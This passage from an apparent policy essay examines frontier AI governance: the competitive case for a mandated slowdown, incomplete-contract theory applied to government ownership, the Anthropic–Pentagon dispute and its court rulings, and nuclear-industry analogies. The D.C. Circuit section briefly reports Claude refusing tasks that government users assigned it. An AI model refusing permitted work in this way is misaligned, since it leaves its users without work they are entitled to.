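The fourth proposal gives a rough measure of the effect of competition. Anthropic intends to try a 14-day waiting period on its own, but it is asking for a law four to six times as strict. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment and may lengthen it. Still, the gap is what one would expect from the careful company in the worked example, which would accept a burden if its rivals had to bear it too.

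A company can slow down alone by about the length of its lead, so "cannot slow down alone" is still too strong. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that in theory the companies could slow down whenever they liked. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that Amodei measures in months. A developer that stopped for a year would fall behind its American rivals, and the public would still face the risks of their models. InfoCom reports Amodei's warning that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

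The people who say competition lowers safety standards also stand to gain from the claim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Rules that kept every company at its present speed would favor the leader. But Karpf fully accepts that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because the others might. He objects to letting the industry police itself, which supports binding public rules more than leaving the companies alone.

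The companies may also be unable to solve the problem by agreeing among themselves. On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies that make them, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work, but they argue that a joint decision deprives customers of the progress that competition would bring. No court has yet decided whether the public statements of September amount to an agreement. In November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) published advice for developers in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

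This leaves companies free to take precautions on their own, when doing so hurts them most, but nervous about coordinating with competitors. Amodei has asked the government to mediate safety talks between companies or at least permit them. A statute would be safer, because companies can obey the same law without making an agreement with one another.

Some critics think his proposed law is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want to go further than their employers and stop training new models entirely, according to Ya Libnan's reprint.

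### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards through a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is compatible with commercial success and market pressure then leads others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

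In the worked example, this raises the developer's own benefit from the safeguard. If researchers are scarce enough, a reputation for safety could be worth more than the 6 the developer would otherwise lose. The mechanism is believable because staff have unusual power over AI companies, as Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 showed. But the account of how well it works comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits.

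Rivals copied Anthropic's safety policy, and the White House accord took up the idea of outside scrutiny. But the promise to pause spread only in a weaker form, and Anthropic itself has dropped it. The practices that spread most widely seem to be those that recruits can see and companies can afford. A race to the top can therefore produce a good deal of testing and disclosure but not a long delay, which is the most expensive safeguard.

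Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence over others when it leads, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is pursuing both superintelligence and better safety, and encouraging its rivals to do the same. He believes its best practices are still inadequate and that the gains in safety therefore don't justify the acceleration. He also notes Amodei's concession that a company in second place can still raise others' standards, which weakens the argument that a company has to lead.

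### Rival governments in the same position

Even if a law or a state takeover ended the race between American companies, the American and Chinese governments would each bear the full burden of their own caution and share the benefit with the other, as companies do. EA Forum's *ai race* adds that a race between governments could raise the risk of war between great powers more directly than a race between companies would.

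In the race model, merging companies into national projects could raise the risk of disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With μ = 1, four companies with an enmity of 0.25 would all take full precautions, while two governments with an enmity of 1 would have a 50 percent chance of disaster. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, but companies that share investors and exchange staff probably mind losing to each other less than the US government minds losing to China's.

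The United States' lead over China also limits how much it can slow AI development. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He wants to protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. The United States could then use some of its lead to work on safety.

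Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this would provide enough time. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China insisted on racing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei stems from how hard the technical problem is. American rules and a protected lead might be nearly enough if a year or two of extra work would make superintelligence safe, but no lead that either man describes would be long enough if that work took a decade.

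An agreement would also have to offer China something. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that slowing down while Washington still restricts its access to chips would be strictly worse for Beijing, which would give up its chance to catch up through better methods and might stay in second place permanently. It proposes that the United States relax its restrictions in exchange for both countries slowing down together. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions while seeking cooperation. His approach protects the American lead if talks fail, but it gives China less reason to reach an agreement.

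## Whether contracts and law can give a government what ownership would

A government that wants safer models, better-guarded weights or a model its armed forces can rely on can pay for them in a contract, require them by law, or own the developer and direct it to provide them. Ownership matters because officials can't write down in advance everything they will ever want. If they could, all three approaches would lead to the same result.

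### Incomplete contracts and residual control rights

Contracts leave gaps because nobody can foresee every situation and courts cannot verify everything the parties care about. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and they call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves unsettled a residual control right. The owner normally holds this right. For example, if a lease covers rent and repairs but does not mention solar panels, the landlord decides whether to put them on the roof.

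Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used this idea to work out when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a private company. They think debates about privatization often confuse ownership with competition, since a government can make several public bodies compete and a private company can be a monopoly. Ownership determines who holds the residual control rights. They add that any regulation can be treated as an incomplete contract with the company, so their reasoning applies when a government directs a company as well as when it buys from one.

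### The model of Hart, Shleifer and Vishny

In the model, one manager runs a facility, such as a prison, that provides a service to the government. The contract describes a basic service that is worth B<sub>0</sub> to society and costs the manager C<sub>0</sub>. The manager can put effort e into finding cheaper ways to work and effort i into finding better ones, which changes the benefit and the cost:

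B = B<sub>0</sub> − b(e) + β(i)

C = C<sub>0</sub> − c(e)

Here c(e) is the money saved, b(e) is the quality lost by saving it, and β(i) is the quality gained from improvements, minus their cost. Each unit of effort lowers the manager's payoff by 1. The government can see what the manager has done but cannot prove it in court, so no contract can forbid the harmful savings or reward the improvements.

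A private owner can cut costs without the government's permission. The owner keeps all the savings, and the government bears the resulting loss of quality. The owner earns nothing from an improvement unless the government agrees to pay for it, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both savings and improvements, so the two sides bargain over what a saving is worth after subtracting the lost quality. But the government could replace the manager and keep using some of the manager's ideas. If the manager leaves, a share λ (between 0 and 1) of an idea's value is lost. The manager can bargain only over that share and receives half of it.

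Each manager adds effort until the gain from one more unit equals its cost. A prime, as in c′(e), marks the gain or loss from that unit.

| Who decides | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2)β′(i) = 1 |

When cutting costs, the private owner ignores the damage to quality, b′(e), and so cuts too far. The owner also does too little to improve the service, because half of the gain goes to the government. A public manager takes the damage into account but puts too little effort into both cutting costs and improving the service. The manager works as hard on improvements as the private owner only if λ is 1, meaning that nobody could replace the manager.

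An example with invented functions shows how the balance shifts. Suppose c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i, and each dollar saved lowers quality by a fixed amount. The table shows society's total gain over the basic service, minus the cost of the manager's effort.

| Quality lost per dollar saved | Best possible | Private owner | Public manager, λ = 0.5 | Public manager, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 7.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
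| 50 cents | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 90 cents | 4.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

When savings do little harm to quality, the private owner's stronger incentives are worth having. When each dollar saved destroys 90 cents of quality, the owner works so hard on nearly worthless savings that society would have been better off with the basic service. With these functions, public ownership becomes better once a dollar of savings destroys more than 33 cents of quality if λ is 1, or more than 63 cents if λ is 0.5.

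Hart and colleagues prove that private provision always costs less, but that its quality may be higher or lower. They also show that public provision is better when the harm from cutting costs is almost as large as the savings, provided that improvements matter little or that public employees have nearly as much reason to make them as private contractors do.

### Prisons, weapons and armies

Prisons come close to meeting the conditions under which a government should provide a service itself. The American accreditation standards of the time had 463 items, but most required a prison to have a written policy without specifying what the policy should contain. In New Jersey, ESMOR won a contract for an immigration detention centre with a low bid that assumed cheap staff. The contract specified the types of workers ESMOR had to hire, but the company could still hire guards who had previously guarded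 goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues admit that they have no systematic evidence on quality, but they think governments should keep maximum-security prisons public because a contract cannot define well enough when guards may use force.

They reach the opposite conclusion about weapons procurement. A buyer can specify and test a missile's performance, which limits the harm from cost-cutting, and new designs matter so much that a private supplier's stronger incentives are valuable.

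They would not privatize the police or the armed forces, because the owners could hold the country to ransom. Their extreme example is a company that owns the nuclear arsenal and demands a huge payment before it will act in an emergency. A general could try the same thing, but a government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a private owner, and that might come too late.

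Foreign policy belongs with the state for a related reason. If a government hired a private firm to run its State Department, it would have to renegotiate the contract, and pay, whenever events changed its view of another country.

### Where frontier AI fits

Innovation is valuable in frontier AI, as it is in weapons, and a buyer can test whether a model finds software flaws or summarises reports accurately. Safety and security are more like prisons. A contract can require a developer to have a written plan for protecting its weights, but it is much harder to specify how carefully staff must follow the plan, or how a model must behave in a situation nobody has imagined. A developer can therefore save money on safety and security without obviously breaching the contract.

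Whether the comparison with an army holds depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own machines can withdraw it in the middle of a crisis, a danger already familiar from Ukraine's reliance on the Starlink satellite service. Once a company has given a government a copy of the weights, it can't do this and has power mainly over the next model. That power still matters a great deal because models become outdated within months.

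The model fits AI less well when it comes to people. Residual control rights cover chips, buildings and weights, but not researchers. A few researchers are very hard to replace, so λ is high, which favours public ownership. But the manager in the model cannot leave for a competitor, whereas OpenAI's staff threatened to do so in 2023.

Hart and colleagues also first assume that the government wants what is best for society. When they relax this assumption, they find that corrupt politicians privatize too much because they can sell contracts for bribes, while politicians who reward supporters with public jobs privatize too little. The model leaves out a government that uses the service against its own citizens, a danger that was part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

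### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding that it should. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

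In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Such a clause gives the government the residual control rights over use, because it may then do anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before anyone knew what AI could do with data about Americans.

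The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had also said at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because a commander cannot wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operations beyond the limits on use. But letting one side grant or refuse an exception during a crisis gives it the kind of power that Hart and colleagues warn against.

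Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude either as too dangerous to use or as too important to go without.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Lin wrote in her March ruling, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that under these orders the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor. In early March, Hegseth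 formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

### Judge Lin's ruling

In California, Anthropic challenged the presidential ban, the contractor boycott and one of the designations. In March Lin suspended all three, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation broke the law Hegseth had relied on, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

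The government's own conduct weakened its case. Its whole written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile, dated after the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

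Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later abandoned that claim. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

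It is harder to tell whether Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused his terms or because it refused them in public. The government argued that he would have done the same after a private refusal. Lin replied that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and praised its work. This does not fully answer the argument, since Anthropic had not rejected an ultimatum from the secretary in those years. The scale of the response supports her better, because a fear that Claude might fail in a weapon does not explain a boycott of Anthropic by companies whose use of Claude had nothing to do with the military.

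Lin did not make the Pentagon buy anything. It could always have changed suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it do so.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Anthropic challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

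On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. This case concerned a 2018 law that covers a wider range of conduct. The law applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that a developer manipulates a model's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, even if it has no bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

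The majority thought the Pentagon had good reason to worry. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users gave it, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. Katsas found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

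The evidence for this fear was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. In the best-known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

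Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
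|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Does the designation stand? | No | Yes |

The two readings of the law are compatible because Congress worded the two statutes differently, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The courts' accounts of the Pentagon's motive are much harder to reconcile. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use the model.

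A military buyer needs to know whether a product will work, whatever the supplier's reasons for limiting it. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could apply to any of them. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise says the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose limits conflict with its needs. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That opacity is a reason to test every model thoroughly, but it is weak grounds for excluding only one company's models.

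### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argued that Hegseth had not given it the required notice and chance to respond, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of retaliation.

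A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration asked the court to reject the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open then.

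Even if the designation survives, it gives the Pentagon much less than ownership would, because it lets the government exclude Claude but not use it on the government's own terms. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. If only one company had the model that the armed forces needed, excluding that company would hurt the government too.

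### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat, to invoke the Defense Production Act, came closer to what an owner could do. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, and presidents have mostly used it to direct the supply of physical goods. These have ranged from steel and ships to medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer.

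The Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and fulfil it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, pay companies to expand production, and demand information from them. Biden's 2023 reporting duty for large training runs, since revoked, was based on the power to demand information. An executive who wilfully disobeys a priority order can face a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

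The government could probably use a priority order to get an existing model sooner, or to get computing power before other customers. Using one to remove Anthropic's limits would have been harder. The regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer refuses its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms and that a Claude without them was a different product. The government could have answered that Anthropic already negotiated special terms for military customers, so it had no fixed terms. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has had to choose between these arguments.

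The Act also exempts employment contracts from its priority orders, so a president can order a company to do defence work but cannot use this power to stop its researchers from quitting.

jhallard imagines what might happen if the government won the legal argument anyway. Officials make a developer retrain its model to stop refusing military requests. The developer obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual. Several senior researchers leave, investors start to worry about political interference, and customers turn to better models. The government ends up with control over a company that has fallen behind. This is one anonymous insider's invented scenario, and some staff might welcome military work. But it identifies a limit that ownership would not remove, since an owner can't force skilled people to do their best work either.

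The original Act let the president requisition property for national defence, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Act is therefore a much weaker basis for seizing the AI companies than Ackerman supposes, and a president who wanted to take one over would need another law.

### Paying for what the government takes

If a law allowed a takeover, the government would still have to pay the owners. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts normally set at the property's fair market value. Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing, but an ordinary statute could not override this constitutional requirement.

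The protection extends beyond buildings and machines. In a 1984 case brought by the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. Model weights that a company keeps secret would probably qualify. If the government copied them, the company would keep its own copy but lose exclusive possession. Courts measure compensation by what the owner has lost, so the government might owe fairly little for a copy that stayed on military networks, but far more for one it shared with other suppliers.

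Buying a whole company would be expensive. OpenAI's March valuation was about $852 billion, close to a year of American defence spending. But a company's right to compensation does not let it stop the government, which can often take the property first and argue about the price afterwards.

When officials can achieve a goal by restraining a company, regulation is usually much cheaper for the government than ownership. The government normally owes no compensation for a rule that lowers a company's profits, unless the rule goes so far that it becomes a taking. Since a 1978 case about New York's Grand Central Terminal, courts have judged this by weighing the rule's economic effect, what investors could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. A safety test that delays a release by 30 days would probably cost the treasury nothing, while an order to hand over a model's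 weights would probably require compensation.

### The steel-seizure case of 1952

In April 1952, hours before a planned national steel strike, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman feared a shortage of weapons. The companies' managers continued to run the mills on the government's behalf.

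The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants during labour disputes. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures at the time, but the government had not used the Act's procedure, which it told the Court was too slow. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

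Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. If Congress has expressed no view, the president's power is uncertain and depends heavily on circumstances. A president who seized an AI developer by decree would be in a weak position, because Congress has let the old requisition power lapse and has not replaced it. If a new statute authorised the seizure, the president's power would be at its strongest, and the dispute would be mostly about compensation.

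The case counts against jhallard's working assumption that a government will find a way when the stakes are high enough. Truman was fighting a war and faced a real threat to military supplies, and he still lost in court in under two months. But Congress can change the law, and might do so quickly after a serious AI incident.

The steel case also limits seizures more clearly than it limits the government's choices as a customer. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's ban violated the separation of powers, though she blocked the ban on other grounds.

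### An elected government and a supplier that refuses

The government's basic argument is that voters elected the president, who is accountable for how the country defends itself, and did not elect Amodei. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks of using AI against the risks of withholding it. An army would struggle to plan a campaign if it had to follow a different set of moral limits for each supplier.

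Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a narrower version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential technology reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's side argues first that a company is free to refuse work. If it discloses its limits before signing, the government can decide whether to accept them. Former senior security officials made a related argument in a court brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, saying that the Constitution forbids the government to threaten punishment without a trial to make a supplier comply. If officials can punish open refusals, companies will also have a reason to hide doubts about their own products, and a military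 that hears only from agreeable suppliers may discover a model's weaknesses in combat.

These positions are closer than the insults in February made them seem. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Lin agreed. Thayer accepts that a company can refuse a deal. They disagree about whether a company may sell a model and keep some say over its use, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on this.

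The democratic argument also supports Congress more than it supports the secretary. The Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause leaves the limits to the law, but no American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's rules on human judgment in their use are its own policy, which a secretary can rewrite. If Congress set limits on autonomous weapons and on the analysis of Americans' data, the clause would include them automatically. Anthropic would then have much less reason to insist on private limits, and a commander would not have to ask a company what the rules were.

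A better contract could settle some of the remaining problems. The two sides could agree on exceptions in advance, so that nobody has to ask for permission when one is needed, and Anthropic could promise long notice before it stops supplying new models. The Pentagon could also buy the right to retrain its own copy of Claude, which would let it do most of what an owner could do with that version. Anthropic would probably refuse to sell that right, since the Pentagon could use it to remove the two limits. But no contract signed today can guarantee that the people who build the next model will cooperate.

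## What nuclear energy, uranium enrichment and space launch show

Almost everyone who proposes an arrangement for frontier AI compares it to an earlier technology. The US-China Commission cited the Manhattan Project, Belfield cited the F-35, and Forethought cited Intelsat. People can easily pick a comparison that suits their conclusion, so it helps to ask the same questions about each one: whether the government could specify what it wanted, whether the technology had civilian customers, whether anyone could control access to the key material, and who would have paid for a disaster.

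Nuclear energy, uranium enrichment and space launch are good test cases because the United States changed the roles of government and private firms in all three, long enough ago for the results to be visible.

### DuPont and the plutonium plants

Companies and universities ran most of the Manhattan Project's government-owned plants and laboratories. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the Los Alamos laboratory. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors that produced plutonium at Hanford, Washington, the largest single construction project of the war.

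General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, tried to recruit DuPont in the autumn of 1942. After a week reviewing the physicists' work, the company's engineers concluded that regular production by 1945 was possible but unlikely, even on favourable assumptions. DuPont took the job anyway. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, the government would pay all the company's costs plus a fee of only one dollar, because DuPont feared being accused of war profiteering, as it had been after the First World War. The government would also own any patents and cover DuPont against every loss and liability, while DuPont insisted on complete control of the work.

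Groves signed the letter of intent on 1 December 1942, a day before physicists in Chicago achieved the first controlled chain reaction. At that point, nobody could have written a specification for a plutonium plant or set a sensible fixed price. The government could say only what it wanted the plant to produce, so it paid whatever the work cost.

DuPont had promised to leave the business after the war, and it did so in 1946 despite a plea from the secretary of war. The government kept the plant, the patents and the plutonium, and General Electric took over as contractor. In 1950 the government asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina for the hydrogen bomb programme. DuPont again charged a dollar. It had only just received the first one, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*, because closing the Hanford contract had taken so long. DuPont ran the Savannah River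 site until 1989.

A government could copy this arrangement by owning the data centres and model weights and hiring a developer to run them, which would let it replace the operator without losing the model. But plutonium was a side job for DuPont, which lent out its engineers and then went back to making chemicals, whereas frontier models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither could work for a dollar and still pay for the computing power it has ordered, and neither would want to hand over its patents and leave. Hanford also had only one customer, so the government could close off about 600 square miles and move out some 1,500 residents (National Park Service, *About Hanford*) without interrupting a service that anyone else used.

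### From state monopoly to private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the nuclear programme from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also made the core of the technology a government monopoly. The government would own all material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, including material that did not yet exist, according to the law review article *Nuclear Power*.

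This monopoly lasted eight years. By the early 1950s, critics complained that the law shut out private enterprise, overemphasized military uses and imposed too much secrecy. Congress rewrote the law in 1954 with President Eisenhower's support. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)* explains that companies could now own nuclear facilities and use nuclear fuel, but the Commission kept legal title to the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

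The first full-scale nuclear plant built with private money opened at Dresden, Illinois, in 1960. Today 94 reactors supply about a fifth of US electricity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the regulating to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Huddleston and DeHaven fear a similar conflict of interest if the government buys shares in AI companies, but the nuclear case suggests that officials can become too attached to an industry even when private companies own it.

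The transfer to private owners was possible partly because officials could separate civilian material from military material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for ordinary reactors contains 3 to 5 percent, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. An inspector can measure the percentage, and a thief who stole reactor fuel would still need an enrichment plant to make a uranium bomb from it. (Used fuel also contains plutonium, which is why governments worry about plants that extract it.)

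Frontier AI has no scale comparable to uranium enrichment. Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and someone who stole the weights could retrain them to remove the model's refusals at a small fraction of the original cost. Belfield's threshold for training runs is an attempt to give officials a measurable limit, but computing power is a much poorer guide to a model's capabilities than enrichment is to uranium's potential uses.

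### The liability cap of 1957

Even after companies were allowed to own reactors, they were reluctant to build them. A serious accident could bankrupt any power company, and insurers would not cover the whole risk at a price that made nuclear power worthwhile. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which aimed to ensure that victims would be compensated and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping private companies out.

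Under the original Price-Anderson Act, a power reactor's owner bought all the private insurance available, which came to $60 million, and the government covered the next $500 million. The owner owed nothing beyond that $560 million total. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 2005* (2005) reports that weapons contractors received the same $500 million of government cover.

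In 1975, Congress began to shift the government's share of accident cover onto the industry. Each owner of a large reactor now has to contribute after an accident at any other large reactor, so the fund grew as companies built more of them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when the eightieth large reactor received its licence in 1982, private money exceeded $560 million and the government's cover for such reactors effectively ended.

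The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current limit for one accident:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion

The first term is the insurance on the damaged site. The second is the contribution of up to $158 million for each of the 95 reactors the system then covered, plus a 5 percent surcharge. Owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

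So far the fund has been more than adequate. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and cost about $71 million. But the damage to the public from Japan's Fukushima disaster in 2011 has exceeded $90 billion. If an American accident also involved three reactors, liability would be limited to $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid for any damage above that.

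Critics call the cap a subsidy, since reactor owners do not pay for insurance against the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both describe the Act correctly. Price-Anderson creates by law the situation in the earlier example, where a developer skipped a safeguard that cost 10 because it could pay for only part of the damage. The shared fund partly offsets this, because each owner loses money when another is careless. After Three Mile Island, the power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, whereas Altman and Brockman complain that AI developers cannot tell whether their rivals follow comparable standards.

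A fund for AI would have far fewer contributors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million, although companies of their size could pay much more. Deciding which losses the fund should cover would also be harder, because a stolen model can do damage anywhere for as long as copies exist, whereas radiation comes from a known plant and its effects weaken with distance.

Congress also attached conditions to the cap. Owners must hold a federal licence, carry insurance, and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. An AI developer that asked for a similar limit without a licence would be asking for the same protection with fewer obligations.

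### Selling the enrichment company

The government also enriched uranium, first for bombs and later for power companies as well. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 transferred this work to a new government-owned business, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC). USEC took over in July 1993 and leased the Department of Energy's plants in Kentucky and Ohio.

In February of that year, Russia had agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled Soviet weapons into reactor fuel over 20 years and sell the fuel to the United States. Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Each government appointed an agent to handle the trade, and the United States chose USEC as its buyer.

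USEC now had two conflicting jobs. It sold enrichment from its own plants, and it bought Russian fuel that replaced some of what those plants could have produced. When the contract price of the Russian fuel was above the market price, USEC lost money on each delivery, and when it was below, USEC had good reason to keep the fuel away from competitors. These incentives were unrelated to how quickly the United States wanted Russia's bomb material destroyed.

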